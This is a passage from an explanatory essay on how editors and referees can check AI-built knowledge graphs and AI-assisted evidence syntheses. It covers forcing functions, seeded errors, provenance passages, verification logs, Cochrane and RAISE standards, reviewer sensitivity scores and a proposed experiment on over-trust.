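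In two designs, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, and one of these also showed how confident the AI was when it was unsure. Three others forced a pause by making participants choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the suggestion. Each participant used two designs, and some worked without AI for part of the experiment. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

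| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people using the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct, compared with 72%). The pause may have led them to reject some good suggestions too.

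The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Participants could see the meal they were judging, but a referee who hasn't read the papers can't decide what they found, so the referee should write down what to look for instead of a verdict.

Planning before using AI also helped in an experiment on writing. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half used software that asked them to specify their goals and divide up the task before the AI wrote a draft. This group wrote better briefs than the others, and still did so on the second brief, when they no longer had the prompts. The experiment didn't test whether planning helps people find errors.

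A written list takes little effort, but a hurried referee can fill it with generalities. The list can also make a referee too attached to a first opinion and too quick to dismiss a surprising edge that is correct.

### Warn reviewers about particular errors

The warning in Pereira and colleagues' experiments helped people who remembered something of the original list, but a referee who hasn't read the papers also needs to know where to look. General warnings seem to do little. Some LinkQ users accepted wrong answers despite the caution icons beside them. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour among five graduate students who were told that an AI system's answers about food and disease might contain errors. The system drew on a knowledge graph, and the researchers had deliberately introduced faults into how it searched the graph and wrote answers. Participants tended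 to read the answer first and then search a table of edges for matching entries, and one was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information".

A more useful warning for the sleep graph would be: "In a trial check of 60 edges, four left out the participants' health condition. Compare every edge with the paper's description of who took part." The trial check takes about two hours, but every referee can use the result. The main danger is that referees will look only for the error named in the warning and miss others, such as a reversed edge, so they should still ask the full set of questions about each edge.

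### Put the source passage beside the edge

The block-copying experiments suggest that small delays discourage people from looking things up, so a reviewer should see the source passage without having to search for it. In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight researchers who used AI for academic writing. The researchers found checking slow. One described copying titles from ChatGPT into Google Scholar to see whether the papers were real, and another valued a tool that linked each statement to the exact place in the paper. The interviews show where researchers lose time, but not whether better links help them catch more errors.

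Reading the source passage can reveal some errors in a graph. Lee and colleagues' system, VArify, answers questions using FoodAtlas, a graph drawn from more than 155,000 scientific papers, and lets users expand an edge to read a supporting sentence. A food scientist who tested VArify doubted an edge stating that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric. The source described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries.

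The scientist opened that passage because the edge seemed improbable, but "walking lowers sleep onset latency" looks plausible, so a reviewer may not open its passage. Lee and colleagues hide passages until users ask for them, to keep the screen clear. That makes sense for a large graph, but the software should automatically show the passages for the 40 edges that matter most.

It should also show the surrounding paragraph and the paper's description of its participants. This takes more space and reviewer time, but makes a lost condition easier to notice. Reviewers still need to open some of the papers to find qualifications that appear elsewhere.

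### Require reviewers to open papers for high-stakes edges

Software can block a verdict on an important edge until the reviewer has opened the paper. But the reviewer can open a file or tick a box in a second, without thinking.

VArify has a step of this kind. It shows a summary of the retrieved evidence, and reveals its answer only after the user ticks a box to certify that they have reviewed the summary and checked the graph for errors. Lee and colleagues watched six food scientists use it. One looked for answers in the graph before ticking the box, as the designers intended, but another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. The researchers don't claim that the step reduces over-reliance. They point out that an AI system writes the summary, so users who trust the summary may miss whatever it omits.

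A check would be harder to skip if it asked for a fact from the paper that doesn't appear in the edge or its passage, such as how many participants had insomnia. If the 40 edges come from 15 papers, the check takes 3 hours and 50 minutes, at ten minutes per paper and two minutes per edge. That is a lot to ask of an unpaid referee, so an editor might have the authors do it before submission and ask the referee to repeat it for five edges. The check can still fail, because a reviewer can ask a language model for the number and paste it in.

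Another option is to make reviewers answer a question that requires thought. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question in an experiment with 214 people, who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers put one error, such as a missing step, in each of three plans. Before giving their final assessment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step, and a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

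People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who considered a failed step accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed reliably from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Asking people both questions had no clear benefit.

The study's accuracy results also contradict each other. People who looked for assumptions were the most accurate group in the unadjusted results, but in an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback were only 0.45 times those of people who clicked "Proceed". The adjusted analysis also reversed which tasks people found easier, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Until someone resolves this, the study is a poor guide to which question reviewers should answer.

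### Mark uncertain edges

Marking doubtful edges can help reviewers decide where to spend their limited time. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and reported that people rely less on wrong answers when an AI system expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". But in the experiment with meals, showing the AI's confidence as a percentage worked no better than giving an explanation alone.

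A note about a possible problem, such as "the passage doesn't describe the participants" or "the system merged two names here", is more useful to a reviewer than a percentage because it shows what to check. Lee and colleagues decided against a single certainty score for VArify because the available measures mean different things. A high name-matching score, for example, shows only that two names are spelled similarly, and the edge could still be false.

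*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called ReasonDiag that marks suspected errors in an AI system's written reasoning. It splits the reasoning into sentences, checks factual claims against web pages and uses logic software to test whether each step follows from earlier ones. It colours suspected errors red and draws lines to later steps that depend on them. A similar display for the sleep graph could show every chain of edges that passes through a doubtful merge.

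In a test on 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of its flags were right. A simpler method, asking GPT-5 whether each sentence contained an error, found about 66% of them, and 43% of its flags were right. Chen and colleagues accept more false alarms because a person can dismiss them, while an unmarked error is hard to find in a long text.

Suppose a tool with ReasonDiag's rates checked the 40 edges behind the conclusion about walking, five of which are wrong. It would flag about 13 edges, including four of the five errors. Checking only those would take 26 minutes instead of 80, but the reviewer would miss the fifth error. The reviewer should therefore check the flagged edges first, then the rest.

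Sixteen people who tried ReasonDiag rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for helping them locate errors. Chen and colleagues had no comparison group, so these ratings don't show that people found more errors with it. Some participants also found the lines hard to follow when many steps depended on each other, which would be a problem in a graph with 2,000 edges.

### Seed known errors

When a reviewer reports no errors, the graph may be very good or the reviewer may have checked it badly. To help tell which, an editor can seed a copy of the graph with known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. The *EduPanel* experiment used the same method.

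For the sleep graph, the editor could reverse one edge, remove the age group from another and replace time taken to fall asleep with total sleep time in a third. The editor could also delete a true edge to test whether the reviewer notices a missing finding. The errors should resemble those the system makes, because a reviewer who spots an absurd edge might still overlook a missing condition.

The results also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose a reviewer finds 6 of 10 seeded errors and 9 real ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewer caught about 60% of the real errors, so the edges contained about

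9 ÷ 0.6 = 15

real errors, of which six remain. Ten seeded errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from 31% to 83%, which gives a total of anywhere from 11 to 29 real errors. With 18 of 30 seeded errors found, the interval would narrow to between 42% and 75%.

Seeding a graph with known errors may also make reviewers more alert. In visual searches, people demand more evidence before reporting rare targets, and seeding makes errors less rare. If the same holds for checking edges, reviewers will catch a larger share of errors with seeding than without it, and their catch rate will overestimate how many they catch in ordinary reviews.

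At two minutes per edge, ten seeded errors add 20 minutes to a review, and the editor needs time to make them. Referees might resent a hidden test, so the editor should tell them in advance that the copy contains deliberate errors, but not where they are. The editor must also keep a list of the errors and delete the copy afterwards, or one of the errors could end up in the published graph.

Catch rates are a better guide to which measures work than reviewers' opinions. People in Kewenig and colleagues' experiment wrote better briefs with the planning prompts but found the AI less helpful and the work more demanding. In the experiment with meals, the more people liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An editor who kept only the measures referees liked might therefore drop the ones that helped. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also found that PaperTrail lowered trust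 without changing how much people edited.

### Record the checks and show reviewers the record

Reviewers can log who checked each important edge, when, which source they opened and what they decided. An editor can then see, for example, that nobody has checked 12 of the 40 edges. The log also helps reviewers, who may not realise how little they have checked.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar kind of feedback with 704 people, most of whom practised fractions with an AI assistant. The assistant gave general guidance by default and complete answers only on request. Between problems, some participants saw a message describing how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. Some could also earn points for a correct answer: 10 if they had used no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result,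 and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Everyone then took a test without AI.

The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised their odds of success on the test (odds ratio 1.51). If half of a group would normally ask for the answer, about 32% would ask after getting the feedback. If half would normally get a test question right, about 60% would do so with the feedback. The researchers found no evidence that the points changed either outcome, which fits the weak effect of bonuses in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

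The software could show reviewers a message such as "You have accepted 31 edges and opened two papers." This is easy to add once the software keeps a log. But Maier and colleagues studied people who were trying to learn, and a reviewer who only wants to finish may ignore the message. A reviewer might also open papers without reading them to raise the count. To discourage this, the log should include a short reason for each verdict on an important edge, even when the verdict is "correct".

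### Map the checks still to do

In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) propose a broader kind of record. They use "verification debt" to mean the checking still to be done on something researchers have already relied on. An untested idea in someone's notes creates debt only once researchers base another claim or a decision on it.

Their remedy is a map of the whole research project. Its nodes are questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, and arrows show how they depend on one another. Each node shows whether a person or an AI system proposed it and whether anyone has checked it, and important nodes also have a named reviewer. At what they call decision gates, work stops until someone has checked everything the next step depends on or the person in charge explicitly accepts the remaining debt.

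A map for the sleep review might begin with the question of whether evening walking helps older adults fall asleep sooner. The authors claim that it does, and cite a trial in older adults with insomnia. Their claim depends on the assumption that the result also applies to people who sleep well. To test this, someone has to look for results in good sleepers, and the gate before the conclusion stays closed until they do. If the test finds no effect in good sleepers, the authors have to narrow the claim and reconsider everything that depends on it.

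The proposal could help referees by showing them which assumptions a manuscript's authors had checked and which they had decided to accept. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest sending a compact version with some manuscripts. They haven't tested the proposal, and they call for experiments that compare it with ordinary AI-assisted work and measure how long it takes to maintain.

They also suggest that AI agents could draft the map and keep it up to date, with people checking the result. But an AI-drafted map is another AI-made graph, so reviewers may over-trust it for the same reasons as the first. If an AI system builds the map from the sleep graph, which has lost the insomnia condition, it may not list the assumption about good sleepers. The map would then show no debt at that point, so the gate would open.

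Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that a polished diagram can make a weak argument look authoritative, and that a recorded check may have been superficial. People can also start accepting debt with a click, without considering it. To reduce these risks, authors can list their main assumptions before they see the AI's draft, then compare their list with the AI's assumptions. A referee can then choose a few nodes marked "checked" and repeat the checks. The map should also cover only the 40 or so important edges, so that a person can read it, because a map of all 2,000 would itself need an audit.

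### Add a second reader or a second model

A second reader should judge the edges without seeing the first reader's verdicts, and the two can then discuss their disagreements. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used this order in *TASTE*, where pairs of AI safety researchers scored research proposals. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair an estimated 53% of the time. The estimate rose to 68% for revised preferences held with strong confidence. Some researchers had misread a proposal the first time, and a second reader of the sleep graph could catch that kind of mistake.

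How much a second reader adds depends on whether the two miss the same errors. Suppose each catches 44% of errors, like *EduPanel*'s experts. If their misses are independent, together they catch

1 − 0.56² ≈ 0.69, or 69%.

But suppose 40% of the errors are invisible to both because the passages leave out a crucial sentence. Each reader then has to catch about 73% of the other errors to reach 44% overall, and together they catch only

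0.6 × (1 − 0.27²) ≈ 0.56, or 56%.

To avoid this, one reader can work from the passages and the other from the full papers. This more than doubles the work, so it makes sense mainly for the edges the conclusion depends on.

A second language model is much cheaper but may share more errors with the first. If software garbled a number in a table when converting a paper to text, two models that read the text will probably both accept the wrong number, even if different companies made them. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that agreement among AI agents is not independent evidence when they use the same sources, methods or earlier outputs. It would be better to give the second model the original paper and have it extract the findings without seeing the first model's edges. A person would still have to examine the differences, because models often extract different true statements from the same text.

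Baig and colleagues also tested whether models can judge research proposals. They selected 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers had a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so even the best score is hard to distinguish from guessing.

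This is a reason not to let a model decide whether a line of research is promising. It is weak evidence about whether a model can compare an edge with a passage, a much narrower task that Acharya and colleagues' model did well. The scores also measure agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

An editor deciding whether 100 papers justify a recommendation about evening walks has to judge whether the graph's edges match the papers, and whether the studies are good enough and similar enough to support the conclusion. For the first judgement, the editor can reasonably have a second model list edges that seem to differ from their papers, and ask a person to check them. The second is closer to the judgement that models made poorly in Baig and colleagues' test, so the editor should leave it to people who know the field.

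## How to judge an AI-assisted research synthesis

The sleep review can still be wrong even if an audit shows that all 40 edges behind its conclusion match their papers. It may omit important papers, rely on badly run trials, give small studies too much weight or draw too broad a conclusion. An editor has to test for each of these problems separately.

### What to test besides the graph

A graph contains findings only from the papers its authors selected. An editor can test the selection by taking a few relevant trials from earlier reviews and checking whether the authors' search finds them. A second person can also screen a random sample of the papers the authors rejected. If that person screens 100 of 1,000 rejected papers and finds one that belongs in the review, the best estimate is that the authors wrongly rejected ten, although the 95% Wilson interval runs from 2 to 54.

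Quality appraisal means judging how far a study's methods support its result. Suppose a third of the walkers in one trial dropped out, and the researchers analysed only those who stayed. People who slept no better may have been more likely to leave, so the trial may exaggerate the benefit, even though the graph's edge matches the paper exactly. Two people should rate each important trial without seeing each other's ratings. The synthesis should also report whether its conclusion changes without the weakest trials.

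Authors have to weigh results that conflict, too. Suppose three trials of 20 people each find that walking shortens the time taken to fall asleep by 12 minutes, and a trial of 400 people finds a difference of one minute. Counting edges suggests a clear benefit, with three trials against one. Weighting each trial by its size gives an average of

(60 × 12 + 400 × 1) ÷ 460 ≈ 2.4 minutes.

A proper meta-analysis combines trial results statistically, weighting each trial by its precision, and examines why the results differ. This requires the size of each effect, which many knowledge graphs don't record, so the editor should check that those numbers came from the papers.

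An editor can test the final inference by giving someone the results and quality ratings without the authors' conclusion and asking what the evidence supports. If that person writes "older adults with insomnia" where the authors wrote "older adults", the authors have probably claimed too much.

### Accuracy by type of statement

An AI system may be good at one of these steps and poor at another. The AI system Kosmos searches the literature, analyses data and writes scientific reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The scientists did their own analyses or literature searches, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The published percentages imply the counts in this table.

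| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was much less accurate when it combined evidence than when it reported a single result. Its reports cite code or a paper for every statement, but these citations did not prevent the errors. Only 19 of the graded statements combined evidence, so the Wilson interval for their accuracy is wide, from 36% to 77%. Nobody graded reports by human scientists in the same way, and people may also make more mistakes when they interpret results. Newer systems may do better, but an overall accuracy figure could still hide the same weakness.

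In one case, Kosmos analysed data on chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and found higher levels of some nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It concluded that the cells were recycling old material rather than making nucleotides from scratch. But the data covered only a single moment, and ruling out new production would require measurements over time. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion isn't definitive. A reviewer who checked only whether the levels had risen would have missed this problem.

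### What current standards require

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence publish systematic reviews or set standards for them. In their joint *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), they allow review authors to use AI if those authors can demonstrate that it doesn't compromise the rigour of the review. Authors remain responsible for the result.

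Authors must disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements. This covers choosing studies, extracting data, rating quality and drafting text about the strength of the evidence, but generally not correcting spelling or grammar. The sleep review would therefore have to name the system that built its graph, with the version and dates of use. It would also have to explain what the system was used for, why it suits this review and what its limitations are, and say whether the authors have a financial interest in it.

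The position draws on RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence SynthEsis), a set of three guidance papers. A version released in March 2026 sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane reproduces in an announcement about a study of AI tools:

| Category | What authors may do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Use the output directly, allowing for known limitations |
| Human verification required | Use the output after a person has checked it |
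| Requires validation within the review | Use the output after testing the tool on the review itself |
| Exploratory and supplementary | Use it for ideas, or alongside established methods |
| Not acceptable | Not rely on it |

The category depends on the task as well as the tool. For example, authors may use AI search agents to explore a subject, but not to run the formal search that determines which studies the review can include.

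In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair distinguish verification, which means checking a tool's outputs, from validation, which means testing how well the tool performs in this review. Reviewers would verify the sleep review's graph by comparing all 2,000 edges with the papers. To validate the system, they could extract findings from 20 papers by hand and compare them with its output, which would give them an error rate to apply, with some caution, to the other 80. Thomas and Hair also say that summarisation is not synthesis, and that each tool in a multi-stage process needs its own evaluation.

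*Right tool, right job*, by Flemyng, says authors currently have to do one or the other for tools based on language models. Before that, they should check how the developers tested the tool. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, compares a student who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper with one who scored 68% honestly. A tool's score is similarly hard to interpret if its developers tested it on papers they had used to build it. Authors also have reason to avoid a tool if they have only the developer's word for its accuracy or no way to audit its output.

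There is no agreed standard for how accurate a tool must be. Flemyng describes the limits chosen for CESAR, a Cochrane study that compares AI tools with ordinary methods in roughly 15 review updates. The researchers will stop using a tool for data extraction if it captures less than 92% of the required data, or if more than 3% of its data contain major errors. They will also stop if the results show it is unlikely to reach a stricter target of at least 97% captured and no more than 2% with major errors.

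Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* (CESAR) defines a major error as one that seriously compromises the data and could lead to a wrong conclusion. The researchers also plan to trace how errors affect meta-analyses and ratings of certainty. Cochrane aimed to have results from CESAR in late 2026. An editor can do the same on a small scale by asking the sleep review team to correct each error and rerun the analysis.

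### How accurate people are without AI

The fair comparison for AI-assisted work is work done by people, who also make mistakes. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction done entirely by people with extraction by a version of the language model Claude, verified by a person, within six ongoing systematic reviews. The reviews yielded 9,341 data items from 63 studies, and the people who judged disagreements did not know which method had produced each answer.

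| | AI-assisted | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Recall (required data captured) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision (extracted data that were correct) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method was slightly more accurate and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, or about 68 hours over 100 studies. Either method left roughly four major errors per study, out of an average of 148 items. The models are now old, and Gartlehner and colleagues note that classifying errors required judgement and that tracking time was difficult.

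Neither method would have met CESAR's 92% minimum for captured data. An editor who applied that minimum only to AI-assisted work could therefore reject the better method. A high standard is reasonable when errors could harm patients, but it should apply to both methods.

In the trial, a person verified everything the model extracted, so the result doesn't show that AI is reliable on its own. Even with that check, 9% of the items were wrong, so a statement that "a human checked the data" doesn't mean the data are correct.

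Missing items were the most common error with both methods. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) similarly found that language models extracting data for meta-analyses had high precision but poor recall. Prompts written for the task raised recall by up to 15%.

People miss whole studies as well. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a person screening abstracts alone has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. They suggest using AI as a second screener in rapid reviews, where one person often screens alone. A tool that misses some studies could still improve such a review by catching others that the person rejected.

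Researchers also drop conditions from findings without AI. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short 1980 letter which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotic drugs. For decades, later authors often cited it as evidence that opioids are not addictive. Leung and colleagues found in 2017 that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the report covered only hospital patients. Leaving out that condition is the same kind of omission as leaving insomnia out of an edge. This is a notorious case, though, so the figure isn't a typical error rate for citations.

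### How reviewers check citations

Fang and colleagues also interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience in computing. The interviewees said they chose a few citations to check, usually those behind the main claims. Some skipped background citations if the argument seemed reasonable, so they could miss a plausible but wrong edge. One said that without expert knowledge of a field, 90% of citations can't be verified.

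In the survey, 88% of respondents named lack of time as an obstacle, 63% had trouble finding the relevant statement in the cited source, and 40% had trouble getting access to papers. Provenance links would help reviewers find the statement, but they would help less with the lack of time and not at all when a reviewer can't open the paper.

Journals and conferences could also give reviewers clearer instructions. Of the 188 people who said they consulted reviewer guidelines, only 14 had seen detailed instructions on checking citations. People who had seen more guidance reported checking more, but this may be because conscientious reviewers read guidelines more closely. An editor could ask referees of the sleep review to open the sources for five named claims, rather than asking them to "check the references".

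People who considered citations more trustworthy also reported checking more of them, though one might expect the opposite if trust led people to skip checks. Perhaps people who check often find that most citations are sound. The survey can't show whether this is the reason, because it recorded only what people said they did. Fewer than 5% of the people invited completed it, and those who did may care more about citations than most reviewers.

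### AI that gathers evidence for reviewers

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI should help reviewers check claims, not imitate their reviews or predict their scores. Busy reviewers judge partly by surface signs, such as technical-looking prose, so a system trained to match their scores would learn to reward the same signs.

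Their argument rests on a simple mathematical model. Let q be the chance that reviewers properly check a paper, and r the variance of the errors they make when judging by surface signs, divided by the variance in the papers' true quality. The correlation between scores and true quality is then

1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r).

If r is 4, raising q from 20% to 50% raises the correlation from 0.53 to 0.71. This formula fits a system in which every paper gets a partial check. But in the model as described, reviewers fully check some papers and judge the rest by surface signs. In that case (1 − q) should not be squared, and the correlation rises only from 0.49 to 0.58. More checking helps in both versions, but the published formula overstates how reliable the scores would be.

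The model also covers authors' incentives. When checks are rare, authors gain more from making a paper look good than from making it correct, and AI makes polish easier to produce. The remedies that You and colleagues propose include random audits of accepted papers and maps linking each main claim to its evidence.

Even a small audit of the sleep review could encourage the researchers to check their own work. If five of the 40 important edges are wrong, an editor who opens the sources for five randomly chosen edges has a 51% chance of picking at least one wrong one. With ten edges, the chance is 78%.

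Some people would prefer to keep AI out of peer review because of bias and the risk to confidential manuscripts. You et al. reply that claims will increase faster than people can check them, so refusing AI would leave more papers unchecked. They support this with a model and an argument but no experiment. The FactReview trial described earlier gives their argument some support, since reviewers found more of the known issues when they had its annotated evidence. But reviewers would still have to check an AI-made map of claims against the sources, as with any AI-made graph.

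### How to report a human check

"A human checked it" could mean four hours spent reading the papers or a quick look at the graph. A useful report would give the number of sources the person opened, the number of seeded errors they found, the number of correct edges they wrongly flagged and the time they took. For the sleep review, the report might read: "One reviewer opened all 15 papers behind the main conclusion, found 14 of 20 seeded errors, wrongly flagged 3 of 60 correct edges and took four hours."

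The number of errors found isn't enough by itself, because someone who flags every edge finds them all. Psychologists combine hits (errors found) and false alarms (correct items flagged) into a measure of sensitivity, often written d′:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A reviewer who flags the same proportion of wrong edges as correct ones has a sensitivity of zero. The table compares three invented reviewers.

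| Reviewer | Seeded errors found | Correct edges flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 of 20 (70%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 0.52 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.2 |
| Ben | 14 of 20 (70%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 0.52 − (−0.25) ≈ 0.8 |
| Chloe | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 0 − (−2.13) ≈ 2.1 |

Ana and Ben found the same number of errors, but Ben was much worse at telling wrong edges from correct ones. Chloe distinguished them about as well as Ana but needed more evidence before flagging an edge. An editor could ask Chloe to report weaker doubts too, but Ben probably needs better information or more time with the papers.

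To count false alarms, the editor needs edges that someone has already confirmed as correct. Otherwise, a real error that a reviewer finds among the unseeded edges would count as a false alarm. If a reviewer finds every error or raises no false alarms, z is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before calculating the rates.

These scores are also imprecise. With 20 seeded errors and 60 correct edges, the approximate 95% interval for Ana's sensitivity runs from 1.4 to 3.0. This suggests that she did more than guess, but the interval is too wide to rank her against Chloe. A journal would learn more by pooling results from many reviews than by grading individual referees.

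### Measuring how much work people hand over

Counts of errors show how well someone checked, but not how much of the work they left to AI. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose a measure for this. Software records a person's screen and actions and divides the work into steps. A language model then estimates the steps that an average person would have needed without AI. If the person took n steps and would have needed m without AI, the score is

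(m − n) ÷ m.

The researchers tested the measure on 40 freelance developers who built small web applications with AI tools of their choice. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, and the one-hour group did score higher on average (0.45 compared with 0.31). Simpler measures, such as the share of code written by AI and self-reported mental effort, did not differ reliably between the groups.

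People with higher scores tended to understand their own code slightly less well (a correlation of −0.15). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out 11 people with fairly high scores and good understanding. The second figure is weak evidence of a general pattern, because it excludes the people who fitted the pattern least. Some of those 11 had used AI to learn about features they didn't know how to build, which suggests that a high score isn't always bad.

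The same difficulty would arise with reviewers. Suppose checking the sleep review's main claims without a graph would take 200 steps. A reviewer who uses provenance links to find and read every passage in 80 steps scores 0.6, while one who accepts every edge after 20 steps scores 0.9. The score doesn't distinguish relying on the graph for searching from relying on it for checking, so an editor would need to see how many seeded errors each reviewer found.

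Estimating how much work a referee would have done without AI is another problem. Many referees wouldn't have opened most of the papers anyway. If a typical referee would have taken only 30 steps, the one who accepted everything after 20 steps scores just 0.33. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that errors in this estimate directly affect the score, and that counting steps may miss mental effort that isn't visible on the screen. For now, the score is more useful for comparing groups in an experiment than for deciding whether a referee relied too much on AI.

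### The missing experiment

None of the studies described so far shows whether people check a claim less because it appears in a graph, because AI produced it or because errors are rare. An experiment could separate these causes by giving reviewers different versions of the same 200 claims, with links to the same passages. Half the reviewers would see a graph and half a list of sentences. Half of each group would read that an AI system had extracted the claims, and the rest that experts had. The researchers would explain the deception afterwards.

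The number of errors would also vary. Every version would contain the same four seeded errors, such as a missing health condition or a reversed relation. Half of the participants would see only those four (2% of claims), and the others would see 36 more, for a total of 20%. Comparing how often people find the four shared errors would make the test equally hard in both groups. Participants would be assigned at random to one of eight combinations.

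Participants should be people who review research in the field. They would have three hours, too little to check everything, and could stop early. The researchers would tell them how much money they would lose for each error they missed, and would record sources opened, errors found, false alarms, time spent and stated trust. The researchers could then work out which checks were worth making, and so distinguish over-trust from a sensible decision to skip a check.

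| Result | What it would mean | What editors could do |
|---|---|---|
| People open fewer sources and find fewer errors with the graph, whichever label they see | The graph format discourages checking | Present the most important claims as text |
| People find fewer errors when they think AI extracted the claims, in both formats | The AI label makes people less careful | Publish the system's error rate beside the label |
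| The AI label leads people to flag more claims, but their sensitivity stays the same | The label makes people suspicious without helping them find errors | Tell reviewers which errors to look for |
| People miss more of the four shared errors when errors are rare | The low-prevalence effect applies to checking research claims | Seed errors, and keep sessions short |
| The graph reduces the errors people find only when errors are rare | Reviewers need the most help with accurate graphs | Require full papers for the claims that matter most |
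| People find as many errors with the graph, in less time | The graph saves time without weakening the check | Give reviewers the graph |

The experiment would need about 365 reviewers in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of the four errors that they find. This assumes some similarity among each person's answers. Testing whether the graph's effect is 10 percentage points larger when errors are rare would take about four times as many reviewers. A smaller study might find no reliable difference only because it had too few reviewers, so the researchers should report how large a difference their results can rule out.
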